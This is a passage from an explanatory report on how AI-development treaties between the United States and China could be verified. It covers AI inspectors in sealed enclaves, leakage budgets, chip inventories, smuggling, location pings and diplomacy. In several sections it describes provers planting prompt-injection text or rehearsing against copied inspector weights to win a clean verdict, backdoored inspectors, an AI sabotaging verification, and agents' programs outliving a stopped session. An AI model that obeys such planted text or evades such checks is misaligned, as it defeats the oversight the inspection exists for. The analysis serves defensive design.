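*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model as the go-between when two suspicious sides have no third party they both trust. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely, but the company does not want to reveal its code. They agree on a model, the exact question and two permitted answers, "YES" and "NO". The model must keep nothing from one job to the next, and both sides must be able to verify which model ran and where information could flow. The paper describes a hypothetical chip with the model built in. Inspectors would X-ray the chip, compare it with its blueprints, then run it inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.

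The paper's only experiment was discouraging. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and now old Google model, had to check whether the points of a network were coloured so that no two linked points had the same colour. It was right 35% of the time and approved only 14% of the correct colourings, so an inspector like this would wrongly accuse an honest prover in 86% of checks. The model did better at writing ordinary code to check the colouring.

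A month later, *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to selling inventions. An inventor has to show an idea to an investor to get paid, but an investor who has seen it has less reason to pay. In the paper's economic model, AI agents for the two sides bargain inside an enclave. If they agree, the enclave releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise it deletes the session.

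The paper also calculates how valuable a secret this arrangement can protect. The secret is split among enclaves from different providers, so that k of them must collude to read it. Each would gain 1/k of its value and pay a penalty C if caught. If each breach has a probability p of detection, and one detection exposes everyone, collusion does not pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

kC × (1 − (1 − p)^k) ÷ (1 − p)^k.

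When p is one half, a single enclave can protect a secret worth C, and three enclaves can protect a secret worth 21C. This result is less reassuring for a treaty, because a fine does little to deter a provider whose own government ordered the breach.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, explains why rival states might want such an inspector. It argues that a treaty to halt AI development would be ineffective without verification, and predicts that states will sabotage any rival project that threatens to give one country lasting dominance. A state that could not see inside a rival's data centre might sabotage a harmless project by mistake, so a credible inspector could help even governments that relied on deterrence.

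### What researchers have built

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype from ARIA, the British agency that also funded the flexHEG reports. An AI auditor searches a private codebase and answers each question with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron tested it on the published code of 21 computer science papers. When he paired the code with the wrong paper, the system detected the mismatch every time.

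Three other questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was complete and tested. Between the two rounds, 18 of the 63 answers to these questions changed, although the code was the same. Rowstron considers these borderline cases, but a treaty inspector would also face many borderline cases. The prototype also only simulated an enclave. Because smaller models that could run inside an enclave reason less well, it sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, an arrangement that a rival state could not accept.

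Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, used models of seven to nine billion parameters on real enclave hardware. An enclave does not stop a model from revealing secrets in its answers, so they trained the models to resist questions designed to extract secrets and had a second model check each answer. They report negligible leakage, even in response to such questions.

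This kind of protection matters most when the inspector can write freely, because a sentence can carry far more information than a yes or no. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, suggests having an AI review a laboratory's code and report findings such as "this code implements a novel training algorithm".

Cankaya would put "inspector agents" in the audit room, but his draft does not specify one. It cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Anthropic's Claude model used measurements such as power draw and temperature to classify chips as either training a model or answering users. It also cites Clio, a system that summarises what Anthropic's customers do with Claude so that staff see only general patterns.

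### What erasure has to remove

A language model does not learn from what it reads unless someone trains it further, so its weights stay the same during an inspection. Each state can confirm this by hashing them afterwards. The secrets are in any files the model has written and in its working memory, which holds the text, the model's intermediate results and its notes. Switching off the power normally clears the working memory. Shumailov and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips had no built-in way to guarantee that nothing carried over from one job to the next, so operators would have to switch them off and on between inspections.

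An inspector that can run other programs is harder to erase. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that stopping an AI agent may leave the programs it started still running. It recommends an independent check for programs that are still running, pending tasks and access permissions still in force. After an inspection, the states could also use the memory wipes that Amodo is testing.

Erasure makes it harder to settle a dispute. If the inspector reports a violation and the prover says the inspector made a mistake, the states can load a fresh copy and repeat the inspection, because the prover still has the material and the earlier hashes can show whether it has changed. This helps only if the same input always gives the same answer, which requires the exact reproducibility that auditors also need to check training runs. Even then, a matching verdict would show that the inspector was consistent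 but not that it was correct.

Rowstron keeps a complete log of the inspection instead, encrypted so that only the prover can read it. An honest prover could use the log to clear its name, but one that had cheated could refuse to decrypt it.

### A budget for answers

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so k answers reveal at most k bits. If each question has four permitted answers, each reply reveals at most two bits. Rowstron allows about 40 questions in a session, which at two bits each limits the leak to about 80 bits.

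For example, a verifier could use up such a budget by asking about a model's size. Suppose the inspector reports whether a model has more than N billion weights, and the verifier may choose N. The prover's model has 700 billion weights, but the verifier knows only that it has a whole number of billions, from 1 to 1,024.

| Question | Answer | Possible sizes left |
|---|---|---|
| More than 512 billion? | Yes | 512 |
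| More than 768 billion? | No | 256 |
| More than 640 billion? | Yes | 128 |

Each answer halves the number of possible sizes, so seven more questions give the exact size. Each of those questions could pass for a reasonable one about a limit on model size.

Fixing the question in advance reduces the leak. If the treaty set N at 1,000 and the inspector gave one answer a day, the verifier would keep getting the answer it expected. If each day had an independent 1% chance of a violation, each answer would reveal 0.08 bits on average, or about 30 bits a year instead of the maximum of 365.

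An inspector that is erased after each session cannot keep track of a budget for the total information it discloses. At 80 bits a session, four sessions would be enough to reveal a 256-bit encryption key. The session count therefore has to survive the erasure, and the prover can keep it because it has to start each session. If several states inspect the same prover and might share what they learn, they need a joint budget.

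As in the audit room, silence and delay carry information. If a reply could arrive in any of 60 different minutes, its timing could carry another 5.9 bits, nearly three times as much as the four-way answer. Rowstron suggests making every reply take the same time, and Duddu and He make their model produce the same amount of text each time and discard the padding.

The number of bits revealed does not measure how much a secret matters. The answer to "Has this model found a flaw in our early-warning system?" is a single bit, but a government might guard it more closely than the model's exact size. The prover would therefore need a veto over the questions as well as a limit on their number.

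### Material written to fool the inspector

The main objection to AI inspectors is that the prover controls what they read. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is examining as text, and may follow text in the material as if it were an instruction. A prover could therefore plant text that steers the inspector towards a clean verdict, an attack known as prompt injection.

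Rowstron accepts that he cannot keep such text out, because the auditor has to read the files to judge them. He relies on a signed record that would later prove the attempt. That might deter a company that could be taken to court. But a state that had obtained a clean verdict would have no reason to unlock the record, and its rival would have no court to appeal to.

The prover could also leave out incriminating material, as it could in an enclave audit. *Hearsay* (2026) finds the same weakness in the sealed logs that AI agents' software keeps. Cankaya's network taps would make such omissions harder.

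The prover can also rehearse, because it will want to examine any program that reads its secrets and so will probably have a copy of the inspector's weights. Shumailov and colleagues warn that openly available models let attackers prepare misleading inputs offline. A state could test millions of inputs in private and submit only those that worked. The risk is greater if the inspector always gives the same output for the same input, because an input that fools the copy will then also fool the inspector in the audit room.

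Rehearsal undermines the random sampling that lets other checks work with little effort. Suppose 1% of the prover's records show a forbidden use, and the inspector recognises only one in ten of them, at random. With 300 checks a day, it would have an 88% chance of finding at least one within a week. But if the prover has tested every forbidden record against a copy of the inspector and kept only those that pass, no number of checks with that inspector will find one.

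Recent experiments suggest that AI auditors can be unreliable even when nobody is trying as hard to fool them as a rival state might. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two OpenAI models examined 24 files of evidence about computer networks and accepted all of them, although each had one visible defect, such as out-of-date information. A simple rule-based program rejected all 24, but its rules had been written for exactly those defects.

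Other models do better in *EAIR* (2026), where AI auditors examined records of AI agents doing office work. Of the 44 records with planted problems, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 missed three, while xAI's Grok 4.20 reported a risk in 18. The best models may therefore be useful inspectors of honest records, but a hostile state would have far more time and skill to deceive them. Cankaya lists this as an open problem and also asks whether inspectors will improve along with the AI systems they monitor.

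### More inspectors, and later ones

Using several inspectors would help if they made different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If the errors of k models have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more similar models could never bring the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. These were ordinary language questions, and material written to fool every inspector could produce more shared errors.

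Choosing models from different countries would not guarantee independence. In *EAIR*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the Chinese model Kimi on 86 of 100 records, but with the American model Grok on only 49.

Using different inspectors can also block verdicts in an audit room that releases one only if its computers agree. If each state's computers ran a different inspector, and two of these disagreed on 14% of records, 42 of 300 daily checks would end without a verdict. It would be better for every group of computers to run all the inspectors and combine their answers by a fixed rule. If one inspector's finding were enough to report a violation, a prover would have to fool them all, but false alarms would also rise. At 300 checks a day, three inspectors that each wrongly flagged 1% of honest records could together produce up to nine false alarms a day.

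Re-examining old records may be a stronger reply. Cankaya points out that the audit room can run new software on records the prover committed years earlier. Even if a prover rehearses against today's inspector, it would have to guess what a future one will detect.

However, the prover would also want to approve the new inspector, and it could first run a copy on its own records and withhold approval if the program found a violation. The treaty could instead let the verifier commit to a hash of each new inspector beforehand and keep the program secret until after the verdict. If the seal held and the answer was one bit, even a malicious program could reveal only that bit. But it could make a false accusation or answer a different question, and the prover could show this only after the verifier had revealed the program.

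A severe penalty for a single detection would make later inspections a stronger deterrent, as in Cankaya's covert-adversary argument. The treaty could also punish planted instructions whether or not they worked, since the hashes would prove that the prover had submitted them. The rule would have to exempt text collected from the web, which contains instructions to AI systems for innocent reasons. Even a severe penalty might do little to deter a government that expected to gain a decisive lead within two years and to be caught only after five.

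### Who trains and certifies the inspector

Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already checked the model for backdoors and shown that it can do the job. Rival states would find it hard to agree on who should do this. An inspector trained by the verifier might contain a hidden signal for false accusations, and one trained by the prover might ignore violations that carried a secret mark. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that the AI itself might try to sabotage the verification.

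Identifying the inspector model is easier than showing that it deserved approval. Duddu and He's system signs a hash of the model's weights, and in an audit room each state could load its own copy, but these methods only establish which model is running.

The two states could train an inspector together by an exactly repeatable method, such as the one used for Open-1B. Each could then confirm that the other had added nothing beyond the agreed data and code, although the agreed data might still contain a backdoor. A model as small as Open-1B would also be poor at understanding what it reads. With present methods, the easiest inspectors to certify are therefore likely to be the least capable.

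Each state could also test the finished inspector on secret examples. If the inspector detected all 300 violations in a test, the states could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 1% of similar violations. But a state that knew a better way to fool the inspector would have a strong incentive to leave it out of the tests and save it for later.

Giving the AI less to decide would be safer. If a rule can be written as ordinary code, an AI could help write the checking program, and both states could read the program before using it. The AI inspector would then handle only the questions that need judgement, and its verdict would start an investigation but not trigger a penalty. Anthropic has similarly chosen not to connect Clio's findings to automatic enforcement.

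## Chips and data centres that no device is attached to

Taps, enclaves and AI inspectors report only on the machines they are connected to, so they cannot detect training on chips that the prover never declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the paper on the hashing gateway, excludes undeclared computers from its scope.

At the example site, one chip does about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The number of hidden chips that could reach the treaty's threshold within a year is therefore

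10^25 ÷ (1.26 × 10^22) ≈ 800.

With the usual eight chips to a server, that is 100 servers.

### Four things to verify

In their working paper for RAND, Baker and colleagues divide verification into declared and undeclared work, with two subgoals for each. For declared work, the verifier has to confirm that models and outputs came from the computation the prover described (subgoal 1A) and that they have the properties the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test (1B). For undeclared work, the verifier has to account for all use of the known data centres (2A) and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips (2B).

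Recomputation serves the first of these subgoals, enclaves and AI inspectors mainly serve the second, and taps and memory wipes help with the third. None of these methods can help with the fourth until somebody finds a machine to examine.

The RAND paper covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips used for several months, so that verification would not intrude on smaller activities. A run on 2,000 chips for six months would do about 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the example threshold. Eight hundred chips working for a year could break the same treaty but would be too few to fall within the paper's scope.

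### Six layers and their shared weak points

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence and call them "largely independent". Three use equipment and three use people.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Use against hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | The AI chip keeps traces of its own work | Only if the chip still reports |
| Network taps | Devices copy the traffic between chips | None until someone attaches a tap |
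| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signs, which analysts compare with the declared work | None until someone installs a meter |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Good, if someone who knows comes forward |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Good, if they question someone who knows |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Good, but hard for other states to check |

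At a declared site, the layers compensate quite well for one another's failures. If the prover has corrupted a chip's own logs, a power meter outside the server may still show work that the logs leave out, and a tap may show the traffic. But taps and sensors both need a small trusted cluster to analyse what they collect. If they shared a cluster, one successful attack on it could compromise both layers.

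Baker and colleagues believe that each layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own, but that is hard to accept for hidden sites. An equipment layer can help there only if every chip leaves the factory with a device attached, or if an inventory shows that no chip is without one. Otherwise the verifier depends on the three human layers, and a state makes all three less likely to work if it staffs a secret project with a few loyal people and keeps them away from foreigners.

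If each human layer has a 50% chance of missing a hidden site and the layers fail independently, all three miss it 12.5% of the time. If instead secrecy defeats all three in 30% of cases and they fail independently in the rest, the chance that all three miss a site rises to about 32%, even though each layer still misses half of all hidden sites.

A project is also more likely to be reported if more people know about it. If 50 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is about 40%. With ten people it is about 10%. The RAND paper lists the number and loyalty of accomplices as the main uncertainty about whistleblowing. It also predicts that states will be able to get around the equipment layers until research makes substantial progress, so an early treaty would have to rely heavily on people even at declared sites.

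### Counting chips from the factory onwards

A verifier could search for secret data centres or track the chips that would go into them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking the chips. Few companies can make them, so there are few places to watch. A covert data centre, by contrast, may be hard to detect, and several small ones can act together as one large one.

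To take an inventory, each state declares its chips, inspectors visit the sites, and the factories' production records supply a separate total. The main concern is chips that the factories made but the inspectors cannot find. The factory figures also need checking, because some chips on every silicon wafer are defective and only the manufacturer knows exactly how many. If a factory makes a million working chips a year and reports 1% fewer, 10,000 chips go unreported. A standard wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, so 800 chips could come from as few as 14 wafers. China also makes AI chips, so the inspectors would need access to factories in both states.

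Serial numbers connect each chip to its later owners. Even without a treaty, comparing import records with the chips found on site can reveal discrepancies. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia surveyed the company's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went.

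Counting servers on a single visit is not enough. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) warns that owners can show inspectors replica servers that do not work and send the real chips elsewhere. Real chips can also be removed after the visit. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report that smugglers installed chips in foreign data centres, waited until they had passed inspection, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Inspectors can detect replicas by having randomly chosen chips do a calculation. If 800 of the 100,000 chips at the example site were dummies, testing about 375 would expose at least one with 95% probability. Cameras at the exits would make later removals harder.

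The prover could also remove working chips from the site by hiding them among the failed ones it discards. If 1% of the site's chips failed each year, it would discard 1,000. The inspectors would therefore have to test the discarded chips or watch them being destroyed.

The inventory would also have to be extremely accurate. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had computing power equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. If an inventory covered 99.99% of 22 million chips, it would omit 2,200, nearly three times the number needed for the hidden run.

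### Chips already off the books

Existing records are far from that standard, as the smuggling of chips past export controls shows. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, although most of these allegations have not been tested in court.

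Epoch AI estimated its total in two ways. It scaled up the known diversions, assuming that investigators find between 10% and 80% of all diversions, and got about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales and got about 700,000. The similarity of the results is some reassurance, but both include a guess about undetected smuggling. Two earlier estimates were lower. CNAS put the number smuggled in 2024 at 140,000 chips, and the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents.

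Nvidia disputes that any of this is significant. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, the company puts the diversion found in recent court cases at less than half of one percent, compared with tens of millions of its chips in approved countries. That may be too little to decide the AI race, but it matters for the example treaty, because half a percent of 20 million chips is 100,000, enough for 125 hidden runs.

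The uncertainty in the estimates makes little difference here either. If the smuggled chips worked as fast as those at the example site, they could reach 10^25 FLOP in ten and a half hours at the central estimate and in a day at the low one. To compile a treaty inventory, the other parties would first have to persuade China to declare chips that its companies were not supposed to have.

### What a ping can prove

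Location checks could make a physical inventory easier to keep up to date. In the version that researchers favour, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 500 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. If the server is in Singapore, a chip in Malaysia can pass this test, but one in Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometres away, needs at least 26 milliseconds.

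Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET compared pings with physical, video and mail-in inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and checks based on a chip's network connections. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET recommends a ping system supplemented by a few inspections.

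Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations but can give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. A fast reply proves only that something holding the chip's key is nearby. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a cheap computer answering pings in Malaysia and use the AI chip in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel therefore propose recognising each chip by tiny physical differences instead of a key. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

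A slow or missing reply is even less informative, because the network may be congested or the chip switched off. If one chip in a thousand were offline for innocent reasons, a worldwide system would have about 22,000 unresponsive chips at any time. Inspectors would have to visit many unresponsive chips to find the 800 in the secret run.

Verifying a treaty also takes more than locating chips. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) separates verifying where chips are from verifying who uses them and for what. A company's Beijing office can rent chips in Malaysia without moving any hardware, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude such rentals.

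A ping system also needs every chip to take part. Nvidia has developed location software, but TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes it as an optional update that customers would install themselves. An exporter could make such a feature a condition of sale, but would have no similar leverage over chips that the other state designed and made at home, or over any chip whose owner had never registered it.

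### A megawatt in an ordinary building

If the inventory missed the 800 chips, someone would have to find the building that held them. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw 560 kilowatts. Doubling that to allow for cooling and the rest of the servers gives about 1.1 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 900 American homes. The newest cabinets hold 72 chips each, so all 800 would fit into 12 cabinets, in a room the size of a large classroom.

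From above, the building might look like an ordinary warehouse or office block. Thermal images would show a warm roof, but many factories have one. Satellites are much better at finding campuses with their own substations and rows of cooling equipment. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their six layers.

Electricity records could reveal a customer that uses a megawatt day and night, without the evening and weekend dips of an office. But the prover's government has authority over the grid and could withhold or alter the records. It could also put the servers inside a factory that already uses 20 megawatts, where they would add about 5% to electricity use.

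Purchases leave smaller traces. C4ADS, an American non-profit, used procurement records to follow 56 chips worth $1.7 million to Chinese institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Reuters examined more than 150 tenders, contracts and other documents and, according to Fakti.bg, found Chinese projects worth about $3.2 billion that depended on Nvidia technology. A secret military programme would try to avoid leaving such records.

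The Vanguard's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that the security firm Lava found only 32 advanced Nvidia chips, which were visible because their operators had left monitoring software open to the internet. The IP addresses appeared to be in China, but Lava cautioned that the hardware might be elsewhere, with its traffic routed through China.

The detection limits below are rough estimates from these cases and the power calculation, not results from trials against a state that was hiding its computers.

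| Method | Smallest site it might reveal | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Tens of megawatts, or more than 10,000 chips | Use several existing buildings |
| Electricity records | About a megawatt, or 700 chips | Share a factory's supply, or falsify the records |
| Purchase records | Dozens of chips | Buy through shell companies or from a state factory |
| Exposed software | A few servers | Disconnect the site from the internet |

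The lower the treaty's threshold, the easier a violation is to hide. A secret run of 10^27 FLOP in a year would need about 79,000 chips and 110 megawatts, which would be difficult to conceal from satellites, suppliers and several hundred employees. Detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP by the same means would depend largely on luck. That may be acceptable if declared laboratories can train much larger models under inspection, because a secret model at 10^25 would then probably be of limited use. It would be more dangerous if the treaty had frozen everyone else at that level.

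### Smaller sites and better methods

The 800 chips do not have to be in one building. With methods like DiLoCo, ten sites of 80 chips could train separately and combine their results every hour. Each site would draw about 110 kilowatts, as much as a small supermarket. A run of 10^25 FLOP might train a model of about 300 billion weights. At one byte per weight, sending a full copy of the weights every hour requires about 0.7 gigabits a second, which an ordinary commercial fibre line can carry.

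Memory limits how far the prover can divide the work this way. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 4.8 terabytes for this model, which 60 chips with 80 gigabytes each can just hold. Newer chips with more memory would allow smaller sites. Each additional site also brings in more people who might talk. If every site needed five staff who understood what they were doing, ten sites would bring the number back to 50.

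*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of 5,000 chips might jointly do a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. It suggests restricting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, leaving enough capacity to send answers to users but too little for training. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, a group would need about eight megabits a second to send its output. With a limit of ten megabits a second, sending the 300-billion-weight model once would take almost three days, which would make joint training much slower. Inspectors can impose the limit only at sites they know about.

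A cheat could also start from an existing model, including one trained by somebody else. Suppose the prover completes a declared run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, copies the weights to hidden chips and continues training there. Eighty chips could perform another 10^24 FLOP in a year, bringing the total to 10^25. No log would accompany the weights, because the hidden chips have no guarantee processor to read one. Leak limits on the declared site's cables are meant to keep the weights inside, but they would not help if the developer had released the model to the public.

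Better training methods have a similar effect. If they reduced the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, 800 chips would be enough in the first year, about 270 in the second and 90 in the third. Faster chips reduce the number further. Epoch AI's figures imply that one Nvidia B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The inventory would have to become more accurate every year to give the same assurance, or the states would have to keep lowering the threshold.

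### Traces in published weights

In November 2026 Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, claimed to have identified a developer's chips without access to the developer's buildings, staff or records. He reported that the published weights of six Chinese models contain patterns from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require an American licence for export to China. Developers often do not disclose which chips they use. Hugging Face's *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no recoverable public signal of the chips in more than 40% of the cases in its training analysis.

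Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, explains how a model's files can indicate which chips trained it. Training starts from random weights, which software generates from a seed using many parallel workers. The number of workers depends on the chip and affects where each random number goes. In a simplified example, one worker's numbers fill positions 1, 49 and 97 if there are 48 workers, but positions 1, 41 and 81 if there are 40. Training changes most weights, but a few keep their starting values, including some for symbols that never occurred in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for those that reproduced the surviving values.

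He then tested some of the matches on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit, and changing the seed by one broke the match. An older H100 could not reproduce the rows, but it did reproduce the surviving values in DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026) adds that the method's results matched the developers' own statements for all 24 models whose hardware was public.

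This is strong evidence about the starting values, particularly for V4-Flash. A specially configured AMD chip could still explain the other five models, though this is unlikely. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and that DePue cites reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic without naming them.

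The conclusions about training are weaker because a developer could create the starting weights on one kind of chip and train on another. According to DePue's report, quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), the findings "do not establish where the chips were located" or whether anyone broke export controls. The companies might have rented Blackwell chips abroad. DePue also estimated that the largest runs needed thousands of chips, but those figures depend on assumptions about training time and efficiency that no one can confirm from the weights.

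A treaty verifier could use the method to question a state's declaration of its chips. If the state listed only older chips but its companies published models with Blackwell patterns, the state would have to explain where the Blackwell chips were. The method would not reveal a model whose weights stayed secret. It would also be easy to defeat now that DePue has published it, because a developer could generate the starting weights on an ordinary processor and move them to any chip.

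## Whether the United States and China would accept it

Even a perfect device would be useless unless both governments were willing to install it. Each would have to allow equipment that its rival trusted inside its data centres and open its chip records. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed only to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents.

### A hotline and an unwritten promise

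The Biden administration discussed the risks of AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* ranks these talks among the summit's most important results, but warns that concerns over access, verification and relative advantage could easily disrupt them. In Manhattan on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept American limits on chip exports out of the discussion.

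Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

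The announcement did not define what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify, and who would answer the call. According to the American broadcaster VOA, the channel was still not working in mid-November, and senior officials were contacting one another directly.

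Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's summary of the talks promised greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The next day Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement on military operations, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

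None of these steps includes verification. Each government chooses what to report over a hotline, while a sealed device would report a violation even if its host didn't want it to. The military promise would be particularly hard to check. A device might confirm that a command system had waited for a person's approval, but not that the person had thought about the decision. Udinmwen notes that the governments also have to decide which operations are major and how much human involvement is enough.

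The nearest thing to joint technical work is a plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which Bessent described before the summit. Sharing a method gives neither state access to the other's models, but if experts from both countries agreed on a test, an enclave could later run it on a secret model.

In military talks, the two countries were making slow progress even on a simpler agreement, a memorandum on preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Their officials had met in November to discuss crisis communications and unsafe encounters at sea. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

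Both governments also lack information about their own companies. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents. China has wider powers over its companies but divides AI supervision among several agencies. A treaty would have to fill these gaps first, because a government can't declare a training run it doesn't know about.

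### What Chinese and American researchers could agree on

Researchers have discussed verification more openly than the two governments have. Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve that includes Chinese, American and European scholars, published their paper five days after the Shenzhen meeting. They draw on past cooperation to examine how to turn the aims of AI policy into "concrete, checkable claims". A commitment to "declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP" can be checked, unlike a commitment to "develop AI responsibly".

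The paper discusses three approaches to verification, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Roughly, human inspectors and outside auditors would belong to the first, zero-knowledge proofs to the second, and network taps or devices attached to chips to the third. The paper treats the approaches as complementary, which makes sense because a proof about a declared run can't reveal a hidden data centre, and an inspector who finds one may not be able to tell what its chips have computed.

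The paper cautiously concludes that public authorities and industry will need to be involved in finding arrangements both countries would accept. It also considers how the two countries could develop technology they both trust. Each would initially distrust a device the other had built alone, however well it worked.

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing is more confident. She writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. It can do this for small calculations but not yet for frontier training. Her article is better evidence of support for verification at a leading Chinese university than of the technology's readiness.

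### The summons to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with American export limits. The US government had just allowed Nvidia to resume selling the chip to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in advanced chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technologies as mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied there was one, and its security chief, David Reber, wrote that such features would be a gift to hackers.

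The lawmakers' best-known proposal was the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have location verification before export. Sellers would have to tell the department if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere unauthorised or that someone had tampered with it. The bill did not require a remote shut-off, but it ordered a study of further security features that the department might later require.

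A location check based on timed replies discloses much less than an audit of training. But a Chinese buyer would have difficulty confirming that the chip does nothing else, since nobody can fully examine a modern processor without destroying it. Chips in China would also report to an American system, with no equivalent Chinese monitoring of chips in the United States. A treaty could make the monitoring mutual, but Chinese officials who first encountered the technology as an export control would have good reason to be wary of it.

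China has a related worry about American safety proposals. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, points to a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei called for slowing frontier development, but also for blocking chip sales to China and preserving the American lead. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such proposals by their effect on competition as well as on safety. American policy gives Beijing reason to do so. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

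The September talks left out chip controls, which probably made the hotline easier to discuss. A treaty on training would have to address them, because its inventory must cover smuggled and rented chips. China would want Washington to promise not to use the inventory to tighten the controls.

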